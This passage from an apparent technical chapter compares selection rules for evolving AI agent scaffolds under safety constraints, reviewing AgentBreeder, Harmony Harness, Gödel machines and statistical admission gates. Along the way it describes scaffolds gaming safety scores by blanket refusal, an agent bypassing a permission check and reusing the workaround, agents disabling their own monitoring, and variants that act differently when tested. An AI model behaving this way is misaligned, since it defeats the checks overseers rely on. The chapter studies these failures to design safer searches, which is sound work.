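These feasibility rules rank the five agents A, D, B, C, E. The third rule gives a population of unsafe variants a direction to improve in, which the death penalty doesn't. But D ranks above B, so an agent that solves 55 per cent of tasks is more likely to become a parent than one that solves 70 per cent and breaks the safety rule in 2 per cent of tests. Huang and colleagues consider such rankings mistaken when the infeasible variant is close to the limit, since a small change might make it both feasible and better. Their objection is reasonable for choosing parents but much weaker for choosing which agent to deploy.

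The ε-constraint method adds a tolerance, ε, and treats every variant with V ≤ ε as feasible, then applies the same rules. With ε = 0.05, A, B and D are all feasible, and B wins on performance. With ε = 0, A wins, and with ε = 0.10, C wins. Extra violations within the tolerance carry no penalty, so with ε = 0.05, a version of B that took forbidden actions in 5 per cent of tests would beat the original B if it solved even slightly more tasks.

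### Stochastic ranking

In stochastic ranking, the outer loop puts the variants in a list and sweeps through it repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. If both neighbours are feasible, it compares their performance. If either is infeasible, it compares performance with probability p and constraint violation with probability 1 − p. The recommended p is 0.45, and Whitacre adds that the number of sweeps should exceed the population size.

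With that setting, A beats B in 55 per cent of their direct comparisons and loses in 45 per cent. It would lose just as often to an agent that solved 63 per cent of tasks and took a forbidden action in every test, because the size of a violation doesn't affect a comparison on performance. Setting p to 0 turns the method into feasibility rules, and setting it to 1 ranks agents on performance alone.

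### Pareto selection

Pareto selection keeps performance and safety as separate objectives. One variant dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A dominates D because neither takes forbidden actions and A solves more tasks. C dominates E because it solves more tasks and takes fewer forbidden actions. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto front, where improving one objective means giving up some of the other.

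NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm of this kind, sorts the population into successive fronts. It removes the first front, finds the variants that no remaining variant dominates, and repeats. The second front here contains D and E. Variants in earlier fronts are more likely to survive. Within a front, NSGA-II ranks variants in sparsely filled regions higher and the two ends highest, so the front's least safe member is among the most likely to survive. If only two places were left to fill from the first front, NSGA-II would keep A and C and drop B.

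NSGA-II can also treat safety as a constraint. It then ranks feasible variants ahead of infeasible ones and uses dominance only to compare feasible variants. This makes sense when developers want to optimize several performance goals, such as accuracy and cost, without trading safety for either.

### What each rule charges for a violation

| Rule | Preferred agent | Performance needed to justify one more point of violation |
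|---|---|---|
| Penalty, w = 1 | C | 1 point |
| Penalty, w = 3 | B | 3 points |
| Penalty, w = 5 | A | 5 points |
| Feasibility rules | A | No amount is enough |
| ε-constraint, ε = 0.05 | B | Nothing up to the tolerance, no amount beyond it |
| Stochastic ranking, p = 0.45 | Varies by chance | Any gain is enough in 45 per cent of comparisons |
| Pareto selection | Keeps A, B and C | Left to whoever chooses from the front |

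Every row uses the same measurements, but the preferred agent changes because each rule trades harm for performance at a different rate. The chapter *Constrained evolutionary optimization*, in a book edited by Sarker, Mohammadian and Yao, similarly concludes from the mathematics of penalties that using different penalty methods is equivalent to using different selection schemes. An engineer who picks a rule because it converges quickly is therefore also deciding how much harm is acceptable. Pareto selection postpones the final decision, but the search still uses part of its budget to breed from C.

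### Quality-diversity archives

A quality-diversity archive, such as the one in MAP-Elites, keeps the best variant of each kind. The designer chooses features that describe a variant, such as the number of tools an agent uses, and divides their possible values into cells. A child competes only with the variant already in its cell.

Such an archive can include safety in the score that decides which candidate holds a cell, make it a condition for holding any cell, or use it as one of the features that define the cells. With cells for no violations, violations up to 0.05 and anything higher, the archive would hold A, B and C, and an engineer could see how much performance they would give up for each level of safety.

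Local competition also lets some bad variants survive. If E used a different architecture from C, it would be in a different cell and stay in the archive, even though C is both safer and more capable. If every agent in a cell is unsafe, the archive still keeps the best one unless it has a safety condition for entry.

### AgentBreeder

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) combines a quality-diversity archive with Pareto selection to evolve multi-agent scaffolds, which are programs that organise several language-model calls into one system. For example, the calls might debate an answer or play different expert roles. The search starts from seven hand-designed scaffolds. In its safety-seeking mode, each generation runs as follows.

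1. The evaluator scores each new scaffold on one capability benchmark and one safety benchmark.
2. An embedding model turns the scaffold's name and code into a list of 12 numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups scaffolds with similar lists. These clusters take the place of fixed cells.
3. The outer loop finds the Pareto front for capability and safety within each cluster, and draws parents from these fronts.
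4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten children by mutating one parent or combining two, with mutation twice as likely. Each mutation follows a short handwritten instruction, and some of these instructions aim at capability and others at safety.

Rosser and Foerster ran this separately on three capability benchmarks, for 20 generations each. DROP tests reading comprehension, MMLU general knowledge, and GPQA graduate-level science. To measure safety, they had the scaffolds answer SALAD-Bench prompts that attackers had strengthened, and a language model judged the answers using yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. They also checked helpfulness with TruthfulQA but did not use it for selection.

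The table gives percentages on 250 test questions held back from the search. The margins of error are mostly between 4 and 6 points. Two seeds tied for the highest MMLU score, and the table shows one of them.

| Run | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Most capable seed | 78.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| | Most capable evolved | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| | Safest evolved | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
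| MMLU | Most capable seed | 81.6 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| | Most capable evolved | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| | Safest evolved | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | Most capable seed | 32.4 | 22.8 | 85.6 |
| | Most capable evolved | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| | Safest evolved | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| | Best on all three measures | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4 per cent with capability maintained or improved, but the results varied between runs. The safest seed scored 40.8 for safety, and the scaffolds chosen from the three runs improved on that by about 111, 107 and 21 per cent. The safest DROP scaffold had the 111 per cent gain but did not maintain capability, scoring 62.0 on reading comprehension, lower than six of the seven seeds. The MMLU run is the best case for the method, since its safest scaffold roughly doubled the seeds' best safety score with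 no loss of capability, though it lost about 10 points of helpfulness.

To choose the best scaffold, Rosser and Foerster excluded those that gamed the safety test and added the capability and safety scores of the rest. Adding the scores is equivalent to a penalty with a weight of 1, so a point of safety counts as much as a point of capability. The Pareto selection used for the previous 20 generations had not set a relative weight for the two scores. Under a rule that allowed only a small loss of capability, the DROP run would have produced a different winner.

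Rosser and Foerster also ran the search on capability alone. Safety scores then rose only modestly, so the large gains come from something in the safety-seeking mode. That mode both selects for safety and instructs the mutating model to make scaffolds safer, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Rosser and Foerster argue that the safety objective helped capability too, by making the evaluation less noisy. The evidence is mixed, since the capability-only search reached 72.3 on DROP, lower than the 79.0 reported above, but 41.2 on GPQA, slightly higher than 39.2.

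In an adversarial mode that rewards harmful answers instead of safe ones, the same method can also make scaffolds less safe while leaving them about as capable.

The scaffolds used GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model that gave safe answers to well under half of the test prompts with any of the seed scaffolds. A current model with better safety training would leave less room for improvement.

### Selection rules compared on coding agents

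AgentBreeder used only one selection method. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compared several on a single task, evolving a coding agent's scaffold so that the agent writes code that is both functional and secure. Code is functional if it passes the project's tests and secure if it withstands a working attack, which the agent never sees while writing.

Harmony Harness maintains several scaffolds at once, each the best so far for a different balance of safety and performance. Gemini 3.6 Flash analyses a scaffold's failures and edits the scaffold, and the edited version can replace up to two scaffolds with similar balances. For a given balance, the system minimises the following score.

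T = max( λ₁·(F* − F), λ₂·(S* − S) )

Here F and S are the scaffold's functionality and security, F* and S* are the best values any scaffold has reached so far, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of functionality and security. Only the larger weighted shortfall counts, so if that was already security, a child scaffold can't make up for worse security with better functionality.

A score of this kind can also select compromises that no penalty weight can. Suppose agent B in the earlier example solved 65 per cent of tasks instead of 70. It would still be on the Pareto front, but C would win for any w below 1.9 and A for any w above it. At exactly 1.9, A and C would tie at 0.62 and B would score 0.612. With the largest-shortfall score, where the lowest value wins, weights of 0.2 on performance and 0.8 on violation would select B, which scores 0.032 against 0.038 for A and 0.080 for C.

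Yu and colleagues tested the rules on 30 tasks from SecRepoBench, where an agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the code was functional, secure, and both.

| Selection rule | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
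| Alternating between the two goals | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Hard security threshold | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Largest weighted shortfall | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The hard threshold raised security by only 3.3 points. Yu's team explains that the rule gives no further reward for security once a scaffold meets the threshold. Allowing violations up to ε has the same weakness, since violations below ε aren't penalized. Thresholds are therefore a poor way to find out how much safety is achievable, though they work well for enforcing a known requirement. The result doesn't mean that constraints are worse for safety in general, since a higher threshold would have required more security.

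The largest-shortfall rule beat the weighted sum by two tasks out of 30, on the same tasks that guided the search. All the evolving versions in the table also shared two other features of Harmony Harness. One separates general edits from benchmark-specific ones, and the other plans a different workflow for each task. Without these features, the largest-shortfall rule reached only 63.3 per cent on both goals together. Yu and colleagues accept that the rule alone does not account for their results.

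Functionality and security also conflicted little. By the last generation, one scaffold was the best on both, so the Pareto front had shrunk to a single point. Better tools for building and testing code apparently helped with both goals. The choice of rule should matter more where safety and performance conflict, as they did in AgentBreeder's DROP run.

Yu's team also compared Harmony Harness with two other systems on kinds of vulnerability the search had not seen. One was the Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to combine both goals in one reward, and the other was Meta-Harness, which also rewrites scaffolds. The figures are changes in security, in percentage points, relative to the scaffold before evolution.

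| System | SecRepoBench: search tasks | New kinds | BaxBench: search tasks | New kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, functionality only | +3.3 | −3.4 | +3.6 | −7.1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, single reward | +20.0 | 0.0 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +20.0 | +21.4 | +10.7 |

Every system lost at least 45 per cent of its gain. One task is worth about 3.5 points, so the small changes mean little, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain fell from 20 points to zero, a loss of six tasks. A safety score measured on the search tasks can therefore greatly overstate what the search has achieved. Harmony Harness kept about half of its gain, which Yu and colleagues attribute to real feedback from attacks and to storing general fixes separately from fixes for one benchmark.

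The scaffold evolved on BaxBench, a set of web-backend tasks, raised security by 15.5 points but lowered functionality by 2.0 on 357 short programming problems from another benchmark. An earlier system, SoS (2024), evolved a single prompt for both usefulness and safety. Yu and colleagues object that one part of an agent can undo a safety gain in another, which is a reason to score the whole agent even when the search edits only its prompt.

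### Safety scores that reward refusing everything

AgentBreeder's safest scaffold scored 95.2 for safety and 49.6 for helpfulness. It had learned to give a stock refusal to questions outside its domain. Almost any test for harmful answers counts a refusal as safe, so a search that rewards safety will quickly find this strategy.

Selecting for capability as well did not prevent this here, even though an agent that refuses everything solves no tasks, because the two benchmarks look different. The capability questions have short or multiple-choice answers, while the safety prompts call for long ones. A scaffold can do well on both by answering the capability questions and refusing the safety prompts.

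Rosser and Foerster caught the problem by measuring helpfulness after the search, so they didn't choose the scaffold in the end. It could still have been a parent during the run, because selection used only capability and safety. Making helpfulness a constraint would remove such scaffolds earlier. A minimum helpfulness score of 80 would have excluded this one, along with the most capable GPQA scaffold, which scored 57.6, and the safest MMLU scaffold, which scored 76.0. Part of AgentBreeder's safety gain would then have disappeared. Adding a helpfulness score reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because selection can also favor scaffolds that exploit loopholes in that score.

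A better defence is to require both properties on the same task. Harmony Harness's main measure counts a task only if the same piece of code passes the tests and resists the attack, so an agent that wrote nothing would score zero. Separate averages don't show how many solutions do both. If 70.0 per cent are functional and 66.7 per cent are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 36.7 to 66.7 per cent. In the search for security alone, that share was 46.7 per cent, the same as before evolution, even though security had risen by ten percentage points.

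For an agent that answers questions, the equivalent would be to pair each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar, and give credit only if the agent refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. An agent that refuses everything or answers everything then gets no credit.

### Unsafe variants as stepping stones

Most research on constraints recommends keeping some infeasible variants during a search. This helps because the best feasible solution often lies at the limit, like min(x+x·x, 10) in the valve example, and a search can approach the limit from either the feasible or the infeasible side. Rahimi and colleagues describe an algorithm called IDEA that reserves a share of the population for infeasible variants, which preserves more variety than NSGA-II.

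A common compromise is to tolerate violations early and forbid them later. Tao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RDEx-CSOP*, describe an algorithm that does this with a shrinking ε. If N is the number of variants in the current leading group and t is the fraction of the evaluation budget already spent, the algorithm computes

k = max(1, ⌊0.8·N·(1 − t)²⌋)

and sets ε to the k-th smallest violation in the group. After 80 per cent of the budget, ε is 0. Applied to the five agents, k starts at 4 and ε at 0.10, so C ranks first. Once the search has used 10 per cent of its budget, k is 3, ε is 0.02 and B ranks first. At 20 per cent, k is 2, ε is 0 and A ranks first.

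The algorithm had the highest total score of four entries across the 28 numerical problems in a 2025 competition. Its advantage was mainly speed, since the four entries' final solutions did not differ significantly in quality. The competition compared whole algorithms, so we can't tell from it how much the shrinking tolerance contributed.

Infeasible variants might also be useful if the goals or limits change during a search. Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, tested this on 14 small numerical problems, most of which changed in this way. Stochastic ranking was the fastest to reach a good solution when it found one, and a penalty with a weight of 2.5 found one most reliably. Feasibility rules and the ε-constraint method had the lowest average errors, which were similar. If keeping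 slightly infeasible variants helped a lot, the ε-constraint method, which allows them, should have done clearly better than the feasibility rules.

The case for stepping stones is weaker for agents than for numerical problems, because scoring an unsafe agent means letting it act. The tolerance, ε, also needs an absolute ceiling, because in Tao's method it depends on the violations in the population. If nearly all the early agents were dangerous, the search would accept nearly all of them as feasible. A child can also inherit unsafe behaviour that the tests don't cover, even when its measured violation is zero.

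A search could limit these risks by keeping infeasible variants in a separate archive, running them only in isolation, and admitting only kinds of violation that cause no lasting damage. An agent that sometimes exceeds its time limit is a reasonable parent, but one that has learned to switch off its own monitoring is not, even if it is close to the best feasible design.

### Violations that should not be averaged

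Total violation adds different harms together. Suppose one agent leaks private data in 1 per cent of tests and formats its answer wrongly in 5 per cent, while another leaks data in 5 per cent and formats everything correctly. Their totals are 0.06 and 0.05, so every rule above that relies on total violation would rank the second agent as safer. Huang and colleagues' general penalty formula gives each constraint its own weight, which can correct this ranking. Pareto selection can instead treat each harm as a separate objective, but with many objectives few variants dominate any others, so selection becomes weak.

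Dividing the total violation by the number of constraints, as Tao and colleagues do, also means that, when ε is fixed, an unsafe agent can become acceptable just because more constraints are added. Suppose an agent has a violation of 0.10 on one of two constraints and none on the other, for an average of 0.05. If an engineer adds eight constraints that the agent satisfies, the average falls to 0.01. With ε set at 0.02, the agent fails before the addition and passes after it, although its behaviour has not changed.

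Averaging over tests can hide rare disasters in the same way. An agent that deletes a customer's database in one test out of 1,000 has an average violation of 0.001. Even with a penalty weight of 5, solving an extra 0.5 per cent of tasks would offset the penalty.

Harm that no performance gain would justify therefore needs its own constraint, with a limit of zero and no tolerance. The search can apply feasibility rules to that constraint first and use penalties or Pareto selection for the rest. It also has to use the worst result from any test instead of the average. Even so, an agent that deletes a database in one run out of 1,000 on average has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without doing so.

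## Testing and proving safety before a variant is kept

Admission gates for new variants range from requiring a proof of safety to accepting a clean result on a short list of tests. A sound proof covers every run, including rare cases that tests can miss. The choice of gate matters because the outer loop copies whatever passes. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, earns a high task score and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. Later versions can inherit the skill long after the original task has ended.

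### The Gödel machine's proof requirement

The Gödel machine works on its task while searching for proofs about possible rewrites of its own code. Before each rewrite, it must prove a statement that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, calls the target theorem:

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep running the current code)

Here u is the utility, typically the expected sum of all rewards over the rest of the machine's lifetime. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so the theorem compares the new code with everything the search might find later. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal.

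That conclusion depends on axioms that an engineer supplies. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware, which events bring rewards or costs, how the environment can respond, what the initial code is and how to calculate the utility. The machine can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what it observes in its own memory. If an axiom about the environment is wrong, the machine can still accept a harmful rewrite on the basis of a valid proof.

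The proof also protects a safeguard only if the utility function favours keeping it. Suppose a permission check takes time and so reduces an agent's reward by 0.01 units per task. According to the axioms, the check prevents a disaster in one task out of 100,000, and a disaster reduces reward by 100 units. The check prevents an average loss of 0.001 units per task, so the machine could prove that deleting it is useful. Schmidhuber's framework also allows a utility based on the worst case, which would favour keeping the check. But an accepted rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher, so only the proof protects the check.

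For current AI agents, even writing the axioms would be very hard, because they would have to describe how users, websites and a language model with billions of weights might respond to the agent. Finding the proof is also hard. Schmidhuber's searcher has the best possible order of running time, but that measure ignores a constant factor that can be enormous. If the shortest program that writes the proof has 20 instructions drawn from a set of 50, the search could take about 10³⁴ times as long as running that program. Some useful rewrites also can't be proved useful, because any consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic leave some true statements unprovable.

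Schmidhuber replies that such limits matter less for a machine with a finite life, which only needs to show that one option is better than another, not calculate the exact utility of either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the time needed to install the change. This is a fair defence for small, self-contained changes, where evolutionary searches have used proofs successfully.

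### Model checking inside the search

A model checker explores every state a system can reach. If the system can break a rule, the checker returns a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. This is especially useful for parallel programs, because two processes with 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways and an ordinary test tries only one.

Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, used a model checker as the evaluator. In their main example, the specification required that two processes sharing a resource never use it at the same time, and that a process waiting for the resource eventually gets it. The code for using the resource stayed fixed, and the search evolved only the code that runs before and after it.

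The evaluator graded each requirement on several levels of correctness, from no run of the program satisfying it to every run satisfying it. A program that could let both processes in at once got no credit for letting each of them in eventually. This resembles the feasibility rules for agents, except that the checker proves the safety property instead of estimating it from tests.

Each search began with 150 random programs and used only mutation, for up to 2,000 rounds. Many searches first found programs that never deadlocked but could leave one process waiting forever. In one case, a mutation added a line that slightly lowered the program's fitness, because the evaluator penalised length. A later mutation changed a loop condition and produced a fully correct program similar to Dekker's algorithm, a classic solution. Other searches found correct algorithms that are arguably simpler than Peterson's,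 another standard solution.

These proofs cover exactly two processes. When programs must work with any number of processes, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program is correct, so Katz and Peled accept a program once it has passed checks on enough different sizes and arrangements. They also evolve the arrangements, giving high fitness to those that make programs fail. They applied this method to α-core, a published protocol for coordinating several processes. The search found an arrangement that exposed an error in the protocol, then evolved a correction to one line.

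### Turning counterexamples into tests

For short programs without loops, Katz and Peled replaced the model checker with an SMT solver, which determines whether a logical formula has a solution. Here, a solution is an input on which the program gives a wrong answer. If there is no solution, the program is correct for every input of the chosen size. Otherwise, the search keeps the input the solver found as a test for later programs.

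They used this to evolve a program that averages two whole numbers, rounding down. The search went through three versions:

- The first added the numbers and halved the sum. The solver found large inputs for which the sum overflows. With 8-bit numbers, which stop at 255, the sum of 200 and 100 wraps around to 44, so the program returns 22 instead of 150.
- The next halved each number before adding. The solver found that this fails when both are odd. For 3 and 5, it gives 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4.
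- The last computed (X and Y) + (X xor Y)/2, where "and" keeps the binary digits that both numbers share and "xor" keeps those in which they differ. The solver found no counterexample.

Running a stored test is faster than calling the solver, and the growing collection of tests gives the search a smoother fitness score. Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan developed a similar loop in 2017 and called it counterexample-driven genetic programming.

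The same loop would have caught the faulty valve program. If an engineer asks whether x·x can exceed 10 for whole numbers from 0 to 4, a verifier returns x = 4. Adding that input to the tests makes x·x and x·x+1 infeasible, while min(x+x·x, 10) still passes. The engineer still has to choose the right range and limit, because the verifier checks only what the specification covers.

### Checking circuits against the originals

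Most software has no formal specification, but the original program can serve as one for an optimised version, which should compute the same results. For example, AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication in Verilog, a chip design language, to remove unnecessary bits. Novikov and colleagues explain that the rewrite had to pass verification that the modified circuit still worked correctly. Google then integrated it into the design of an upcoming AI chip.

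A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Google had put a circuit design by AlphaEvolve into the silicon of its next generation of AI chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called the design counterintuitive. Engineers are less likely to catch a fault by reading such a design, so they have to rely more on verification.

*CktEvo* (2026) describes an automated loop in which a language model rewrites parts of large hardware designs. The system keeps a revision only after formal verification shows that it is functionally equivalent to the original.

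Requiring a variant to be equivalent to the original preserves the original's faults along with its safeguards. It also rules out changes meant to alter behaviour, such as the better editing tools that the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) gave its agents. An equivalence check could still protect parts of an agent whose behaviour should stay the same. For example, a search could speed up a command filter as long as a verifier shows that the new filter blocks exactly the same commands.

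### Statistical Gödel Machines

When a proof can't be obtained, developers can require statistical evidence before keeping a variant. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a test of whether a candidate scores better than the current version on a stated objective. The test can be wrong, but the method limits the chance of accepting even one change that doesn't help over the whole search.

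An ordinary significance test does not achieve this. If a gate tests 40 worthless changes and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The search worsens the problem by choosing candidates that have already done well, perhaps by luck.

Wu's team therefore separate proposal from confirmation. The search can use development data in any way it likes to find a promising candidate. It must then freeze the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule before collecting fresh evidence. Each confirmation also uses up part of a fixed error budget. In the original schedule, test t gets

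αₜ = 6α / (π²t²)

where α is the total budget. With α = 0.05, the first test may wrongly accept with probability 0.0304, the second with 0.0076 and the tenth with 0.000304. However many tests follow, these amounts never add up to more than 0.05. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it also stays within 5 per cent. Failed tests still use up their share, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

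The 2026 revision of the paper makes that schedule optional, and its simulations use α/[t(t+1)] instead. This gives the first test 0.025 and the tenth 0.000455.

One version of the test works like a series of bets and tracks a number E, which starts at 1. On each new task, X is +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 if they do equally well. The gate multiplies E by 1 + λX, where λ is the size of the bet, and accepts the candidate if E reaches 1/αₜ. If the candidate is no better than the current version, E does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/αₜ is at most αₜ. The gate can therefore check E after every task without invalidating the test. With λ = 0.2 and the simulations' schedule, a candidate that won every comparison would need 21 wins to pass the first test and 43 to pass the tenth.

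### What the gate prevented and what it missed

Wu and colleagues first tried the gate on a numerical method for calculating integrals. The search chose among seven settings, and a setting's score was the share of 36 problems it solved accurately enough. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with a non-improving change (%) | Final score (%) | Comparisons per run |
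|---|---|---|---|
| Better on eight screening tasks | 76.5 | 75.82 | 320 |
| Confirmation, 5 per cent error for every test | 0 | 77.68 | 2,634 |
| Confirmation, shared error budget | 0 | 77.66 | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 47.22 | 0 |

Confirmation clearly helped here, but the shared budget did no better than a fixed 5 per cent level and required slightly more testing. When Wu's team required greater accuracy, even screening alone made no errors, and it reached the same final score with about a third of the testing. The budget's guarantee holds for a search of any length, an advantage these experiments did not need.

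In a second set of simulations, the shared budget, the stricter gate, accepted fewer useful changes than the fixed level, especially when the improvements were small. When the largest available improvements were worth 0.25, the budget accepted 5.03 useful changes per run and the fixed level accepted 5.36. When they were worth 0.10, the figures were 0.32 and 1.30. The budget cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3 and 4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and harmful changes almost never passed either gate.

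The losses come partly from the shrinking error allowance and partly from the particular bet. A change worth 0.10 had a 28.7 per cent chance of confirmation at the fixed level, but only 4.6 per cent if it was the tenth to reach the budgeted gate. The best possible test with the same limit of 512 observations would have accepted that tenth change at most 14.6 per cent of the time. A gate with a fixed amount of evidence per test therefore rejects most small improvements late in a search.

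Wu's team also ran the full procedure on an image classifier, with two confirmations of 25,000 comparisons each. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than the current model, and the gate installed it. The next was 0.43 points better on the development data but slightly worse at confirmation, so the gate rejected it. This shows that the procedure can run, but two decisions in one run are too few to show how often it makes mistakes. In the revised paper, the team no longer counts earlier results on CIFAR-10 (another image task) and LunarLander (a simulated landing task) as certified improvements, because the lower bounds shown for the gains were below zero.

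### Improvement on the stated objective

The guarantee applies only if the evidence is fresh, the candidate stays frozen during the test and the search can't alter the gate. For this reason, Wu's team put the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of how much of the error budget has been used in a protected layer. A Statistical Gödel Machine isn't allowed to rewrite its verifier, whereas a Gödel machine could do so after proving that the change helps.

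Within those limits, the method certifies a higher average score on the stated objective. If the objective is the share of tasks solved, the gate could certify Gong's coding agent because bypassing the permission check helps it solve more tasks. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses. Making safety the objective would help, but a variant with a better average safety score could still cause a rare disaster.

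A safety gate also needs a rule for a child that is exactly as safe as its parent. Requiring a strict improvement in safety would reject almost every such child. Allowing a small decline at each step lets the losses add up. With a tolerance of one percentage point per update, ten approved updates could lower safety by ten points. Comparing each child with a fixed reference version instead of its parent would prevent this.

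Later work applies statistical gates to agents that edit themselves. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, compares the agent before and after an edit on the same tasks, and deducts an allowance for how the edit changes the conditions under which the agent is judged. A self-evolving agent helps produce the data and tests used to judge it, but the usual guarantees depend on these coming from outside. Sengupta does not prove that the complete loop is safe. Sengupta also left this gate out of the live software-engineering runs because it took too long, so those runs don't test how well it works.

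In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for deciding when to adopt an agent's edits to its own prompts, code and tools. They conclude that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-evolution can go.

### How many clean trials are enough

Many safety requirements set an absolute limit, such as misbehaving in less than 1 per cent of runs. The simplest gate runs a variant n times and rejects it after any failure. If the variant misbehaves in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, it passes with probability

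(1 − p)ⁿ

A variant that misbehaves 2 per cent of the time passes 50 trials without misbehaving with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If a search produces 80 such variants, about 29 will pass.

The gate needs about 300 clean trials to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the misbehaviour rate is below 1 per cent, because 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, where n is the number of trials. A limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. With 200 clean trials, matching the largest number of benchmark tasks DGM gives an agent, the rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent at the same confidence level.

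Those figures are for a single variant. A search that tests many variants can use an error budget here too, to keep the chance of ever admitting one that misbehaves in 1 per cent or more of runs below 5 per cent. The table applies Wu's original schedule to this gate. The last column shows how often the gate would reject a variant that misbehaves in only 0.1 per cent of runs, well within the limit.

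| Variant tested | Allowed error | Clean trials needed | Chance of rejecting a variant with a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0304 | 348 | 29% |
| 10th | 0.000304 | 806 | 55% |
| 100th | 0.00000304 | 1,265 | 72% |

The number of trials needed rises slowly, but the gate rejects more and more good variants. The gate could allow a few failures, but it would then need more trials for the same confidence. With one failure allowed, a single variant needs about 470 trials instead of 300.

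All these numbers hold only if the trials resemble the situations the agent will face in use. Running 50 prompts six times each does not provide the same evidence as running 300 different prompts. More trials won't help if the variant behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Reusing the same tests

If the gate used the same 50 prompts in every generation and a variant always responded to a prompt in the same way, the 29 unsafe variants that passed would keep passing. On 50 new prompts, only about 11 of them would pass.

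Children inherit much of their parents' behaviour, including their good results on the test prompts. Ten generations of clean results may therefore provide little more evidence than one. When a child does fail a prompt, the search can try other edits until one passes, and an edit that corrects only the response to that prompt passes just as easily as one that removes the underlying fault. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that accepted revisions can overfit in this way whether the search keeps only the current best agent, maintains an archive or uses Pareto selection, because all three select on measured fitness.

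Drawing tests at random from a large pool reduces the problem. In their image experiment, Wu and colleagues froze each candidate, then tested it on new random draws from a pool of 49,968 confirmation images. They prove that the test stays valid even if some images are drawn again, but only as a test of accuracy on that pool. A long search could still adapt to the pool, so they kept another 12,804 images for a single audit at the end. In that audit, the accepted model beat the original by 12.0 points, close to the 11.9 measured at confirmation. The experiment included only two attempts, too few to show how quickly a longer search would adapt to the pool.

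In Katz and Peled's averaging problem, the search also reuses counterexamples as tests, but this does no harm because the solver checks every input before the search accepts a program. Their programs meant to work for any number of processes have no such final check, and neither do most agents. A search over agents can still keep old failures among its fitness tests, as long as the final test for keeping a variant uses cases that have not influenced the search.

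## Why selection can favour unsafe variants

A safety gate that misses some unsafe variants is a more serious problem when those variants leave more descendants than safe ones, as happens in some searches. Selection spreads an unsafe trait when variants with the trait tend to have higher fitness and their children inherit it. This can happen even if the variants have no goals of their own and the engineers did not want it.

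### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that states this condition exactly. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, counts it among Price's three lasting contributions to the subject. Price intended it to describe selection in general, so it applies to agents in an archive as well as to animals, and in principle to AI systems competing for users.

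Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is any measurable trait of a variant. For an unsafe trait, z can be 1 if the variant has it and 0 if it doesn't, so the average z̄ is the share of the population that has it. The fitness w is the number of children a variant leaves, not its score, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its children.

The derivation in Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, takes only a few steps. If variant i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, its children make up a share qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation. The change in the average trait is then

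Σqᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ

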